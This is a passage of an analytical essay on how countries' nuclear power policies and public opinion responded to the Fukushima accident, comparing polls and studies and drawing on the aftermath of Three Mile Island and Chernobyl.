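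At first the reactors kept running by default, before anyone had reviewed them. Weightman reached his first conclusion after two months, the American task force after four, and ASN after almost ten. The law encouraged continued operation, because a licence stays valid until a regulator finds grounds to act, and in the United States the backfit rule also requires the NRC to justify most new demands on reactors.

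Letting reactors run by default can still be reasonable if the review is quick. The NRC uses a benchmark of one core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, running 104 reactors for the four months of the task force's work carries a risk of about 1 in 300 that at least one core melts. Running them until the end of 2016 raises the risk to about 1 in 17, ignoring any safety improvements in that time. If the hazards were badly underestimated, as at Fukushima, both risks would be higher. The case for running during the first review is much stronger than the case for taking years over the improvements.

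Reactors in all three countries did shut down when a safety concern arose at a particular plant. In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the two reactors at North Anna harder than their design allowed for, and the NRC kept them off until November while engineers inspected them. In 2013 EDF took Dungeness B, on the English Channel, offline for about two months to improve its flood defences, after its post-Fukushima studies had shown that a bank of shingle gave less protection than it had thought. In September 2017 ASN ordered all four reactors at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, to stop because a strong earthquake could breach a canal embankment and flood the plant, a risk that no one had established in the six years the reactors had run since Fukushima.

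## Which conditions decided whether a country closed reactors?

Outside Japan, only Germany shut down working reactors because of the accident. Switzerland, Belgium and Taiwan decided to phase out nuclear power but let their reactors run for years longer, and Italy had none to close. Because closures give only two cases to compare, researchers have mostly compared policy changes. The 2017 study by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which followed government decisions for about six years, is the fullest record of these changes.

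| Response in 2011–2012 | Where | Existing reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Germany, Japan | Eight closed by law in Germany; almost none restarted after inspection in Japan |
| No new build | Switzerland, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, Kuwait | Kept running up to an age limit; Italy and Kuwait had none |
| Pause | China, Thailand, Bahrain | Kept running in China; the other two had none |
| Review only | United States, France, Britain, South Korea, Russia, India, Canada, Sweden, Finland and others | Kept running |

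### Switzerland, Italy and Belgium

Switzerland's five reactors supplied 35 to 40 per cent of its electricity, and in 2008 the government had received applications to build three replacements. It suspended the applications three days after the earthquake. On 25 May 2011 the cabinet proposed to build no new plants and to close the existing ones after 50 years of operation, between 2019 and 2034. The regulator found that all five could stay in service. The ban on new plants became law only after a referendum in May 2017, and the law set no closing dates.

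Italy had given up nuclear power after a vote in 1987. A centre-right government elected in 2008 wanted new plants under construction by 2013. After the accident, the government put the plan on hold for at least a year, but opponents had already collected the signatures for a referendum, and in June 2011 voters overwhelmingly rejected the return to nuclear power. The prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, lost three other referendums on the same day, so some people were probably voting against him.

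A 2003 law required Belgium to close each of its seven reactors after 40 years. In 2009 the government announced that the three oldest could run for ten more years, but parliament never changed the law. After Fukushima the government shelved the extension. In December 2011 it confirmed that three reactors would close by 2015 and the other four by 2025, provided that Belgium first found enough electricity elsewhere at a reasonable price. By July 2012 it had extended the deadline for one of the three, Tihange 1, to 2025.

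### China, Taiwan and South Korea

China stopped approving new reactors, suspended earlier approvals for as many as 25, and inspected every reactor it was running or building. The inspectors finished by June 2011 without finding a serious problem, and no reactor shut down. In October 2012 the government set a target of 58 gigawatts for 2020, down from 80 before the accident. It approved only designs that met stricter standards, which in practice meant the newest generation, and it kept inland sites off limits until 2015. The NEA reports that the new standards could add 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a reactor.

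Taiwan had six reactors and was building two more at Lungmen, and its state power company had been considering another six. In November 2011 the government announced that the existing six would each close after 40 years, between 2018 and 2025, although the country's regulator had no safety concerns about them. Protesters had opposed Lungmen for years. In 2014 the government mothballed one of the new reactors and suspended work on the other.

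After Fukushima, South Korea inspected its reactors, planned about $1 billion of upgrades and kept its goal of getting 40 to 50 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power by 2030. It changed course only in January 2014, when a new energy plan cut the target for nuclear's share of generating capacity from about 40 per cent to 29 per cent. By then, the operator of the Kori 1 reactor had concealed a blackout, and investigators had found forged safety documents, a defect shared by several reactors that forced them to close temporarily. Fukushima may have made the public less forgiving of these failures, but nobody can say how much it influenced the 2014 target.

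Russia, India and most of eastern Europe kept their nuclear plans, and the United Arab Emirates began building its first reactors in 2012. The NEA found no national policy change in North or South America that it could attribute to the accident.

### Focusing events

Political scientists call an accident like Fukushima a focusing event, meaning one that is sudden, rare and harmful, and that the public and officials learn of at the same time. In the theory, developed mainly by John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland, such an event pushes a problem to the top of the agenda but does not provide a solution. For policy to change, someone must already have worked out an alternative and argued for it, and politicians must have a reason to adopt it at that moment. Otherwise attention fades and the old policy stays in place.

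Several of the countries that turned away from nuclear power already had a means of doing so. Germany and Belgium each had a phase-out law to go back to. Opponents of nuclear power in Italy had a referendum ready, and the Swiss government could act at once because applications for new reactors were pending.

Netzer and Steinhilber (2011) reasoned similarly in *The end of nuclear energy?*, a collection from a foundation close to the German Social Democrats. They pointed out that governments had restored the old financial system after the 2008 crisis because no alternative had enough support. They expected nuclear power to fare worse because cheaper and safer alternatives now existed, and wrote that it had no future in democratic societies. This prediction has not held in France, Britain or Finland.

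In *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2012), the political scientist Duane Bratt argued more cautiously that the accident accentuated existing political and economic conditions, and that for most countries the reasons for and against nuclear power did not change. The NEA reached much the same conclusion five years later, finding that countries committed to nuclear power stayed committed and countries with phase-out plans accelerated them.

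This argument can explain too much. In early 2011 Germany had both a long-standing wish to leave nuclear power and a new law extending its use, so either closing reactors or keeping them would have strengthened an existing position. The argument also fits Japan badly, because in 2010 its government wanted nuclear power to supply half of the country's electricity by 2030.

Sweden's response to Fukushima shows that an old phase-out policy was not enough to make a country close reactors. Swedes had voted for a phase-out in 1980, but parliament narrowly overturned it in 2010, the year Germany extended the lives of its reactors. After the accident, the Swedish government said it would not reconsider, even though most of the country's reactors were boiling water reactors, like those at Fukushima. In a May 2011 poll, 50 per cent of Swedes supported nuclear power, compared with 21 per cent of Germans,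 and Sweden had held its national election the previous September. A new coalition took office after the 2014 election and ended the plans for replacement reactors.

Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, offer an explanation that would cover Sweden. They compared 12 established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013, using news agency reports, opinion surveys, parliamentary records and newspaper editorials. They suggest that policy is more likely to change when protest is intense, in line with public opinion and backed by major political allies. Intense protest is in turn more likely where opponents can draw on existing debates and organizations. Germany met all of these conditions in 2011. The researchers drew these hypotheses from the 12 cases, so testing them would require other cases.

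### What the comparisons found

Bratt sorted 35 countries into two groups. All of them had reactors, were building them or had signed contracts for them, except Italy, which had only planned to return to nuclear power. He counted five countries as leaving nuclear power (Japan, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Belgium) and 30 as keeping or expanding it, then compared the two groups' averages.

| Average | Five leaving | Thirty staying |
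|---|---|---|
| Public support for nuclear power, May 2011 | 30.0% | 39.4% |
| Nuclear share of electricity, 2011 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| Reactors in operation | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| Reactors under construction | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Freedom House score (1 is freest, 7 least free) | 1.1 | 2.7 |

He concluded that public opinion and the strength of the anti-nuclear movement mattered, as did cost and the location and scale of the accident, while dependence on nuclear power, the size of the industry and democracy did not matter much. Some of these conclusions are weakly supported. The scale of the accident was the same for every country, so it may explain why most did not leave nuclear power, but not why five did. The poll covered only four of those five countries and 16 of the others, and took place more than two months after the accident, when Germany and Switzerland had already acted. Public support for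 nuclear power was higher in Japan (41 per cent) than in France (34 per cent) or Mexico (18 per cent).

Bratt may also have dismissed democracy too quickly. All five countries that left were democracies, but so were many that stayed, including 11 with the best possible score. Democracy may well have been necessary for an exit but not sufficient, and comparing averages is a poor way to detect that.

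A statistical analysis of 90 countries, with case studies of Germany and Japan, found, surprisingly, that countries with strong "voice and accountability" (roughly, citizens' ability to choose their government and speak freely) were less likely to change their nuclear programmes. Countries with more open media or greater political stability were more likely to change them. Accountable governments may be harder to pressure into changing their plans, while open media may spread alarm.

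This is only a possible reading, because free media and accountable government usually go together. A regression has to separate their effects using the few countries that have one without the other, so the opposite signs may depend on a handful of unusual cases. Only about thirty countries had power reactors in 2011, so most of the 90 could change only a plan, and dropping a plan is a much smaller step than closing a plant that supplies electricity.

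Economic interests may explain part of the difference between Taiwan and South Korea. One comparison of three cases found that a large change required both a simple structure of interests, such as state-controlled nuclear power with no export business, and protest that crossed party lines. Taiwan's reactors belonged to a state company that exported none, while South Korea had won a $20 billion contract in 2009 to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. But Germany closed private plants and had an industry that had exported reactors, so a simple structure of interests cannot be a requirement everywhere.

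### Did countries with similar reactors react more strongly?

If governments had responded to a shared design, the countries with boiling water reactors (BWRs), the type used at Fukushima, should have reacted most. At the end of 2010, ten countries had BWRs, counting Taiwan: the United States, Japan, Sweden, Germany, Taiwan, Switzerland, Spain, Finland, India and Mexico. Four of them (Japan, Germany, Switzerland and Taiwan) turned away from nuclear power in 2011 or 2012. Of the 20 countries with reactors but no BWRs, only Belgium did.

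The difference between reactor types is larger than one might expect from the German closures. If reactor type did not matter, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. Without Japan, where the accident happened, the figure is about 8 in 100.

Governments' decisions suggest that reactor design did not determine which countries closed reactors. The Swiss plan treated three PWRs and two BWRs alike, and Taiwan's applied the same 40-year limit to four BWRs and two PWRs. All seven Belgian reactors were PWRs. Finland and Sweden had the BWRs with the least time before core heat-up in the European stress tests, and neither set out to close them. The United States kept even its Mark I reactors.

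Canada offers a clearer comparison because all its reactors have the same heavy-water design. Ontario held public hearings on two new reactors within weeks of the accident, despite objections from environmental groups. Quebec delayed the refurbishment of its only working reactor, Gentilly-2, which closed in December 2012. According to Bratt, Quebec had abundant hydropower, and support for nuclear power there had been between 17 and 23 per cent for almost a decade. Quebec could therefore do without the reactor, and few people there wanted it.

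The pattern probably has more to do with which countries bought BWRs. Nine of the 20 countries without them were in eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union, where governments mostly wanted more nuclear power. One reason was Russia's gas disputes with Ukraine, which officials in Bulgaria and Slovakia cited in 2009. Italy's government made the same argument that year, but it did not persuade Italian voters in 2011.

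### What so few cases can show

Researchers disagree on which countries changed their nuclear policy. The World Energy Council's *World energy perspective* (2012) listed only Germany, Switzerland and Italy in Europe, omitting Belgium. *The Fukushima Explosion and Comparative Nuclear Energy Policy* counts Taiwan as a case of major change, but Bratt's 35 countries do not include it.

With five cases, including or excluding one country can reverse a result. Leaving out Belgium, which got 54 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, lowers the average share for the countries Bratt counts as leaving nuclear power from 26.1 to 19.2 per cent, which is below the average for those that stayed.

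The cases are also not independent. The Swiss cabinet, the German government and Italian voters all made their decisions between 25 May and mid-June 2011, and each could see what the neighbours were doing. Standard statistical tests would treat these decisions as separate pieces of evidence. Four of the five exits were also in wealthy western European countries close to one another, which makes it hard to separate the influence of wealth, democracy, protest and access to a neighbour's electricity. The cases can still rule out simple rules, such as the idea that an existing phase-out law or a fleet of BWRs is enough to produce an exit.

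### Cheap gas and the recession

The world economy had just come out of a deep recession when the accident happened. Demand for electricity was low in many rich countries, lenders avoided risk, and American shale gas had become cheap. These conditions would have reduced plans for nuclear power even without the tsunami.

The NEA tried to separate these causes by comparing the low and high projections of each country's nuclear capacity that it publishes with the IAEA. Between the 2009 and 2014 editions, the projected world total for 2035 fell from 782 to 679 gigawatts in the high case and from 511 to 399 in the low case. The agency then looked for the reasons country by country. Japan's low projection had fallen by 80 per cent, plainly because of the accident. Russia's plans had shrunk for economic reasons, and American plans because of gas and electricity prices. China's projections had not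 changed. The NEA concluded that Fukushima directly caused little of the change outside Japan, Taiwan and parts of western Europe.

This method is limited because the projections mix government policy with the two agencies' own estimates, and because no forecast can show what would have happened without the accident. The NEA also had some reason to prefer finding a small effect, since it exists partly to help its members develop nuclear power.

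Causes can also combine, so it is misleading to assign each cancellation to just one. Vietnam planned to start building its first reactor by the end of 2014, but negotiations, legal preparations and, reportedly, the accident delayed the project. The government cancelled it in November 2016 because coal had become cheaper and electricity demand was expected to grow more slowly. The NEA took the cancellation as evidence that Fukushima had no significant effect on policy. But a project already under construction would have been harder to cancel, so the delay may have contributed to the decision.

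Gas prices and economic conditions were much the same on 14 March 2011 as on 10 March, so they cannot explain why Germany and Switzerland reversed their policies in those few days. They better explain why companies failed to build reactors in later years. In March 2015, according to the World Energy Council's *Where are we now and where are we going after Fukushima?*, the United States had five reactors under construction, all in states where the owners could pass the cost on to consumers. Ontario had suspended its bidding for two new reactors in 2009, almost two years before the accident, because the price was billions of dollars too high.

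## How far did public trust in nuclear power fall, and for how long?

Public opinion of nuclear power worsened in most countries after Fukushima, but pollsters disagree about how far, and in Britain and the United States the change was small or brief. Japan's ministers and Germany's Ethics Commission both assumed a large shift. In July 2011 the ministers held back reactors they considered safe because many people doubted that they were safe. The commission wrote that the accident had changed how people perceived the risk, but not the risk itself.

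### The social amplification of risk

Some events cause great alarm and large economic losses even though they are minor by the engineers' measure of risk, which is probability multiplied by damage. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. Their four-step account borrows an idea from communications theory, in which a transmitter strengthens or weakens a signal before passing it on.

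1. Something happens, such as an accident or the discovery of a leak. Most people learn of it at second hand.
2. The information passes through what the researchers call amplification stations: scientists, regulators, news media, campaign groups, and friends and colleagues. Each station ignores part of what it receives, interprets the rest and adds its own values. Alarm tends to grow when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it, when it is dramatic, and when it evokes strong symbols, such as the mushroom cloud.
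3. People and institutions respond. They judge the danger by mental shortcuts, political groups take up the issue, and a place or product may acquire a stigma.
4. The responses have effects of their own, such as lost sales, stricter regulation, higher insurance costs and distrust of other technologies. People notice these effects too, which can start another round.

The effects spread from the victims to the company, then to the rest of the industry and sometimes to other industries. For example, Switzerland ordered the burning of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese in the 1980s because of bacterial contamination. French producers at first welcomed their rivals' trouble, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter.

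The same process can also make people worry too little about a hazard. The researchers' examples include smoking and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses.

Some experimental evidence supports the second step. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study in which people passed information about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk they described grew as the information moved down it.

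For reactors, the most useful part of the theory is signal value, an idea that the psychologist Paul Slovic, a co-author, had developed earlier. An accident alarms people partly because of what it seems to reveal about the future. A train wreck can kill many people but cause little concern beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands how trains fail. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much more concern if people conclude that nobody properly understands or controls the technology.

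Fukushima fits this description. The tsunami killed far more people than the radiation, yet the reactor accident changed energy policy in other countries. The accident also seemed to show that experts in a rich country could badly underestimate a hazard. That raises doubts about the people in charge of reactors more than about any particular design, so the doubts could apply to a pressurized water reactor in Bavaria as easily as to a boiling water reactor in Japan.

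### The polls of 2011

The largest early survey was Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011), which covered 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April. Support for nuclear energy fell from 57 per cent before the accident to 49 per cent after it, while opposition rose from 32 to 43 per cent, Together Magazine reported. In Japan, supporters outnumbered opponents by 34 percentage points before the accident and trailed them by 7 afterwards, according to RED C, the Irish member of the polling network.

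The "before" figures are weak because interviewers collected them after the accident, when they asked people for both their current opinion and the one they had held before the earthquake.

Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* (2011) has a similar problem. Ipsos surveyed 18,787 people online in 24 countries, in April according to this press release and in May according to the company's slides. It found that 38 per cent supported nuclear energy, fewer than supported coal, and estimated that 54 per cent had supported it before the accident. To make that estimate, Ipsos counted as former supporters the 26 per cent of opponents who said they had decided recently because of events in Japan, but some of them may have had no opinion before.

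The gap between 49 and 38 per cent does not show that support kept falling, because the two polls used different questions and covered different countries. Gallup International asked about nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the world", while Ipsos had people rate it alongside solar, wind, water, gas and coal.

A poll taken before the accident is a better baseline. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), carried out for the BBC, covered 23,231 people in 23 countries between July and September 2011. GlobeScan had asked the same question in 2005 in eight countries with reactors. People could choose between building new plants, using the existing ones without building more, and closing them all as soon as possible. The table gives the percentages who chose the first and last options in six of those eight countries.

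| Country | Build new plants, 2005 | Build new plants, 2011 | Close all plants, 2005 | Close all plants, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 22 | 7 | 26 | 52 |
| Russia | 22 | 9 | 20 | 43 |
| Mexico | 32 | 18 | 23 | 43 |
| Japan | 21 | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| United States | 40 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Britain | 33 | 37 | 23 | 15 |

In France, the share of respondents who opposed new plants, whether or not they also wanted the old ones closed, rose from 66 to 83 per cent. The two polls were six years apart, so the accident may not explain all of these changes. But support for nuclear power was growing in many countries before 2011, so a comparison with 2005 may understate how far it fell.

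A short dip in American support is hard to see in the polling figures. Ramana (2011) cites CBS News polls in which approval of new reactors fell from 57 per cent in 2008 to 43 per cent in March 2011. Gallup's *Disaster in Japan Raises Nuclear Concerns* reports 57 per cent in favour in early March and 44 per cent on 15 March, but these figures are hard to compare because the first question was about using nuclear energy and the second about building plants.

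### Japan turned slowly

According to *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* (2025), the Asahi newspaper reported in April 2011, a month after the accident, that opposition to nuclear power in Japan had changed little since its 2007 poll. In that poll, 28 per cent wanted to reduce or abolish nuclear power and 53 per cent wanted to keep it as it was. This is hard to reconcile with the Gallup International poll from the same weeks, in which people reported that their own support had collapsed. The questions differed, but the contrast is also a reason to distrust people's memories of their earlier opinions.

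By May 2011, only 34 per cent of Japanese supported nuclear power, according to an Asahi survey reported in *Opposition to nuclear power grows after Fukushima disaster* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2011). In June, about three-quarters favoured a phase-out (Sieg and Kubota, *Three Quarters Japanese Favor Nuclear Power Phase-Out*, Reuters, 2011). A year later, as the last reactors went offline, 70 per cent wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, far more than in the weeks after the meltdowns (Pew Research Center, *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy*, 2012).

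The explosions alone cannot explain such a delay, and what followed them probably mattered more. Eight in ten Japanese told Pew Research Center that the government had handled the disaster poorly. In an Ipsos survey of 24 countries, 28 per cent of Japanese respondents said Japanese officials had communicated honestly, compared with 54 per cent of all respondents.

Even so, most Japanese did not want their reactors closed quickly. When GlobeScan interviewed 1,673 people in Japan in early September 2011, 57 per cent wanted to keep using the existing plants without building more, and only 27 per cent wanted to close them all quickly. Japan was also the only one of the 23 countries surveyed where a majority, 59 per cent, doubted that efficiency, sun and wind could almost entirely replace coal and nuclear power within 20 years. The national majority for gradual withdrawal was enough to make ministers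 cautious about restarts, and local leaders could keep the reactors shut.

### The same people, asked again

Panel studies question the same people before and after an event, so they don't depend on people remembering their earlier views. Swiss researchers happened to have surveyed views of nuclear power in autumn 2010. *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) compared the answers of 790 people five months before the accident and directly after it. *Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) followed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland through a third survey in October 2011. The accident lowered their acceptance of nuclear power.

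The first study also tested a model in which trust affects how people judge the benefits and risks of nuclear power, and those judgements affect whether they accept it. After the accident, the Swiss seemed to weigh these factors in the same way as before, but with less trust and a higher estimate of the risk. If so, a public that trusts its own operators is somewhat less likely to turn against nuclear power after news of an accident elsewhere.

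A separate Swiss survey asks about 700 people each year to rate their worry about radioactive contamination from 1 to 10. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) reports that the average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 to 5.7 in 2011. The rise was modest, but a small shift is enough to reverse a majority as narrow as the one in the canton of Berne, where 51.2 per cent of voters had backed a new reactor in February 2011.

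### Distance, media and earlier attitudes

In *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) used the Gallup International poll to compare acceptance of nuclear power in 42 countries before and after the accident, and to explain why it fell further in some than in others. They found that long experience of running reactors was associated with more favourable opinion before the accident and more negative opinion after it. Support also fell more in countries further from Japan, perhaps because less reliable information reached them.

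Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed the same poll and reached the opposite conclusion about distance. They used multilevel models, which allow for everyone interviewed in one country sharing the same distance from Fukushima. They also left out Japan, and Morocco, where support had supposedly risen by 20 per cent. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, then repeated the analysis for 28 countries, using polls taken before and after the accident instead of people's memories of their earlier views.

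| Condition | Kim and colleagues | Latré and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further from Japan | Larger fall | Smaller fall | No reliable effect |
| Less press freedom | Larger fall | No effect | Smaller fall |
| Having reactors | No reliable effect | No effect | Smaller fall |
| Larger nuclear share of electricity | Smaller fall | No effect | No reliable effect |
| Building new reactors | – | Larger fall | – |

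With so little agreement, none of the national characteristics in the table is a safe explanation. Bauer and colleagues found that distance was statistically significant only when they included Japan, the one country where people had lived through the accident. They also concluded that people who are asked afterwards overstate how much they have changed their minds, which would affect both other studies. The finding about new construction is plausible, since people in a country that is building reactors are already arguing about them, but only one study tested it.

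A country's reaction to Chernobyl in 1986 is a better predictor of its reaction to Fukushima. Across 11 countries, the falls after the two accidents had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bauer and colleagues argue that people far from an accident interpret it through ideas about nuclear power that their country has built up over decades. But 11 countries is a small sample, and another of their results reversed depending on which countries they included. Growing support before 2011 was weakly associated with a smaller fall in a group of 31 countries and strongly associated with a larger fall in a group of 23.

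People also interpret the same accident differently. After Chernobyl, supporters of nuclear power tended to see an isolated event or blame special conditions, while opponents saw proof that the technology was unsafe and became more negative, according to Poortinga (2014). *The impact of accident attention, ideology, and environmentalism on American attitudes* tracked an American panel from early 2010 until just after Fukushima and found that changes in attitude depended on how closely people followed the accident and on their prior beliefs. Kristiansen and colleagues cite a study in which American conservatives saw less risk in nuclear power after Fukushima than before. If some people moved in opposite directions, a steady national average may hide a more divided public.

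The evidence on media coverage comes mostly from single countries. Two leading Swiss newspapers went from a neutral to a rather negative tone after the accident, but less than a year later they were writing about the benefits of nuclear power about as much as before. Swiss opinion, however, became only slightly more positive between 2012 and 2014, Kristiansen and colleagues found in three surveys of 657 to 1,013 people. Coverage may do more to frighten people than to reassure them. The 1988 paper had already made this point, quoting the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

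### Did people distinguish between reactor designs?

No study appears to have examined whether reactor type affected public trust in nuclear power. None of the surveys above included a question about whether the type of reactor mattered to people or whether they knew which type their own country used, and none of the three international comparisons included reactor type as a variable.

The closest poll question on whether people generalized from Fukushima to other reactors is in Ipsos' *Global Citizen Reaction to the Fukushima Nuclear Plant Disaster* (2011). People who had heard of the accident chose between two statements. Sixty-nine per cent chose the one saying that the accident showed "all nuclear facilities are vulnerable" to unforeseen events, so all plans for new plants should stop. The other 31 per cent chose the one saying that it was an unforeseeable and isolated event and the industry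 should carry on. This suggests that most people generalized from one plant to all of them, but each statement combined a judgement about safety with one about policy, and neither fitted someone who thought that only old boiling water reactors on low coasts were dangerous.

Changes in national opinion did not follow reactor type either. The United States had 23 reactors with the same Mark I containment as the damaged Fukushima reactors, yet opinion there was about as favourable to new plants in summer 2011 as in 2005, while opposition rose sharply in France, which had none.

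People in some countries did see their own reactors as different. In Finland, according to Bauer and colleagues, public debate clearly distinguished Japanese from Finnish technology. That distinction was based on country, and a technical comparison would have been less reassuring, because the two boiling water reactors at Olkiluoto would have had less time before their cores heated up than almost any other reactors in the European stress tests.

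### Opinion until 2021

Some of the fall reversed quickly. When Ipsos repeated its poll with about 18,000 people, support had recovered from 38 to 45 per cent, NS Energy reported. Two-thirds of Americans and 59 per cent of the British were in favour. Support had risen in 21 of the 24 countries but had fallen further in Spain, Poland and, most of all, Japan.

The longest international series is less encouraging. Bauer and colleagues collected polls from 1977 to 2016 and calculated each country's acceptance as the number in favour divided by the number with an opinion. Across 32 countries, the median fall after Fukushima was 0.165, enough to leave an evenly split country with about two opponents for every supporter. With other influences held constant, the average fall was about 0.09 across 23 countries. Average acceptance had recovered from the late 1980s until 2011, then began to fall again.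 The database kept only the most favourable poll for each country and year, and question wording varied, so small changes mean little.

After 2016 the evidence comes from national polls and votes, which are harder to compare. Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in May 2017, six years after the accident. In the United States, support on the annual poll question was 57 per cent just before Fukushima, 44 per cent in 2016 and 49 per cent in 2019. The accident is unlikely to have caused a fall that came five years later, when gas was cheap and reactors were closing because they lost money.

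Public trust recovered least in Japan. In early 2021, ten years after the meltdowns, opponents of restarting reactors still clearly outnumbered supporters in the Asahi newspaper's polls, and a majority in favour appeared only after energy prices rose in 2022. By then ten pressurised water reactors had restarted, so a decade of majority opposition had slowed restarts but not prevented them.

### Objections to the framework

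Critics of social amplification theory say that it explains public reactions afterwards but does not predict them. After Fukushima, for example, television viewers in Britain and Germany saw the same explosions, but opposition to nuclear power surged only in Germany. The theory can account for this as amplification in Germany and attenuation in Britain, but it could have accounted for the opposite result just as easily.

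Kasperson and colleagues admitted that they had a framework and not yet a theory, and that its power to predict "must await the test of time". A later study, *Social amplification of risk*, tested part of it on 128 hazard events, comparing physical damage, media coverage and public perceptions with the social and economic effects. Amplification influenced the size of those effects and was systematically related to characteristics of the hazards. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory fits anything, but it is less helpful for Fukushima, where the hazard was the same for everyone and the countries differed.

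Another objection is that the word "amplification" implies a correct level of risk that the public exaggerates. The 1988 paper rejects this implication, stating that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, and that public reactions can correct technical assessments that leave out real harms, such as lost trust in institutions. But it also frames its puzzle as one about risks that experts judge to be minor, which makes the experts' estimate the starting point. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson 2012), published a year after Fukushima, still states the puzzle that way.

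The framework can still hold despite this objection if amplification means only that public concern differs from the expert assessment, whichever is right. Experts had badly underestimated how large a tsunami could hit Fukushima Daiichi, so people who trusted such estimates less after March 2011 were not necessarily exaggerating the risk.

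## Did Three Mile Island and Chernobyl spread in the same way?

On 28 March 1979, about half the core of a pressurized water reactor melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Three Mile Island released little radioactivity, while Chernobyl released an enormous amount. American regulators responded to Three Mile Island partly by stopping reactors that resembled the damaged one. After Chernobyl, reactors of the same design kept running, some for more than thirty years, while Italy gave up its reactors, which were of other designs.

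### The stuck valve

The Three Mile Island accident began when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left a valve closed after maintenance, and nobody noticed for eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The control panel did not show this, and the operators cut the emergency water supply to a trickle. The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor got out, according to a history by the NRC, the American regulator.

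The valve fault at Three Mile Island had occurred 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Engineers asked for a warning to all similar plants, but it got lost in the administration, according to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013).

Babcock & Wilcox had supplied eight other reactors then in service. Their steam generators hold little water and can boil dry within minutes, which leaves operators less time than in other PWRs. Four days after the accident, the NRC told plant owners in *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979) that parts of the incident might have "general applicability" beyond Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

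TIME's *Nixing Nukes* reported that some critics wanted every American reactor shut, while others pointed to the good safety records of most plants and the need for electricity in summer. The NRC stopped only the Babcock & Wilcox reactors. The owners of seven agreed in late April to take them off line or keep them off. They made the backup water supply more reliable, added a signal to stop the reactor as soon as the main supply failed, and retrained operators to deal with small leaks. The seven restarted within months. The eighth, Three Mile Island 1, had been off for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the NRC did not let it restart until 1985.

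This was a response to a shared defect. The same fault had already appeared at a sister plant, and the owners knew what to change before restarting.

### The licensing pause and the new rules

The NRC let reactors of other designs keep running but stopped granting operating licences to new ones. The pause on fuel loading and low-power tests ended in February 1980, when Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee became the first plant to get a licence since the accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #89*. The first full-power licence went to North Anna 2 in Virginia that August. Much of the NRC's staff kept working on the safety review instead of licence applications. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) found that by 1981 about 11 plants were nearly complete but had no licence.

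North Anna 2 is a Westinghouse reactor, and its twin, Unit 1, kept its licence throughout. If the accident had shown that the design was unsafe, the NRC should have stopped both. The pause fits the definition of contagion, and it resembles Japan's in 2011, when ministers held back idle reactors and let similar ones run. However, the NRC had a better reason than the ministers did, because it was still working out its new requirements and a plant is easier to change before it has run and become radioactive.

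Those requirements came mostly from causes that had little to do with the manufacturer. President Jimmy Carter had appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it blamed the accident on human error, institutional weaknesses and mechanical failures, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*.

The NRC then tightened the training, testing and licensing of operators and promoted the use of simulators. It stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every site. Engineers had assumed that the most likely cause of a serious loss of water was a break in a large pipe, so the NRC commissioned studies of how small failures can grow. It set up a new office to collect and study malfunctions at running plants, and such an office might have caught the warning from Davis-Besse. Owners had to plan for evacuating people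 within 10 miles. These lessons applied to boiling water reactors as much as to the type that had melted at Three Mile Island.

### What ended American reactor orders

No American company started building a new reactor for about thirty years after the Three Mile Island accident, and many people blame the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011) argue in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that other causes mattered more. The last order came in 1978, and companies later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 per cent of all cancellations came before the accident, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) give the same share for 1960 to 2010.

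Electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, then by around 3 per cent after the oil shocks. Utilities aim for 15 to 20 per cent spare capacity, but from 1974 to 1984 they had 27 to 41 per cent. Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent just after the accident, which hurt any company with a half-built plant. A 1978 law also opened power generation to independent companies, so investors instead of customers began to carry the risk of cost overruns.

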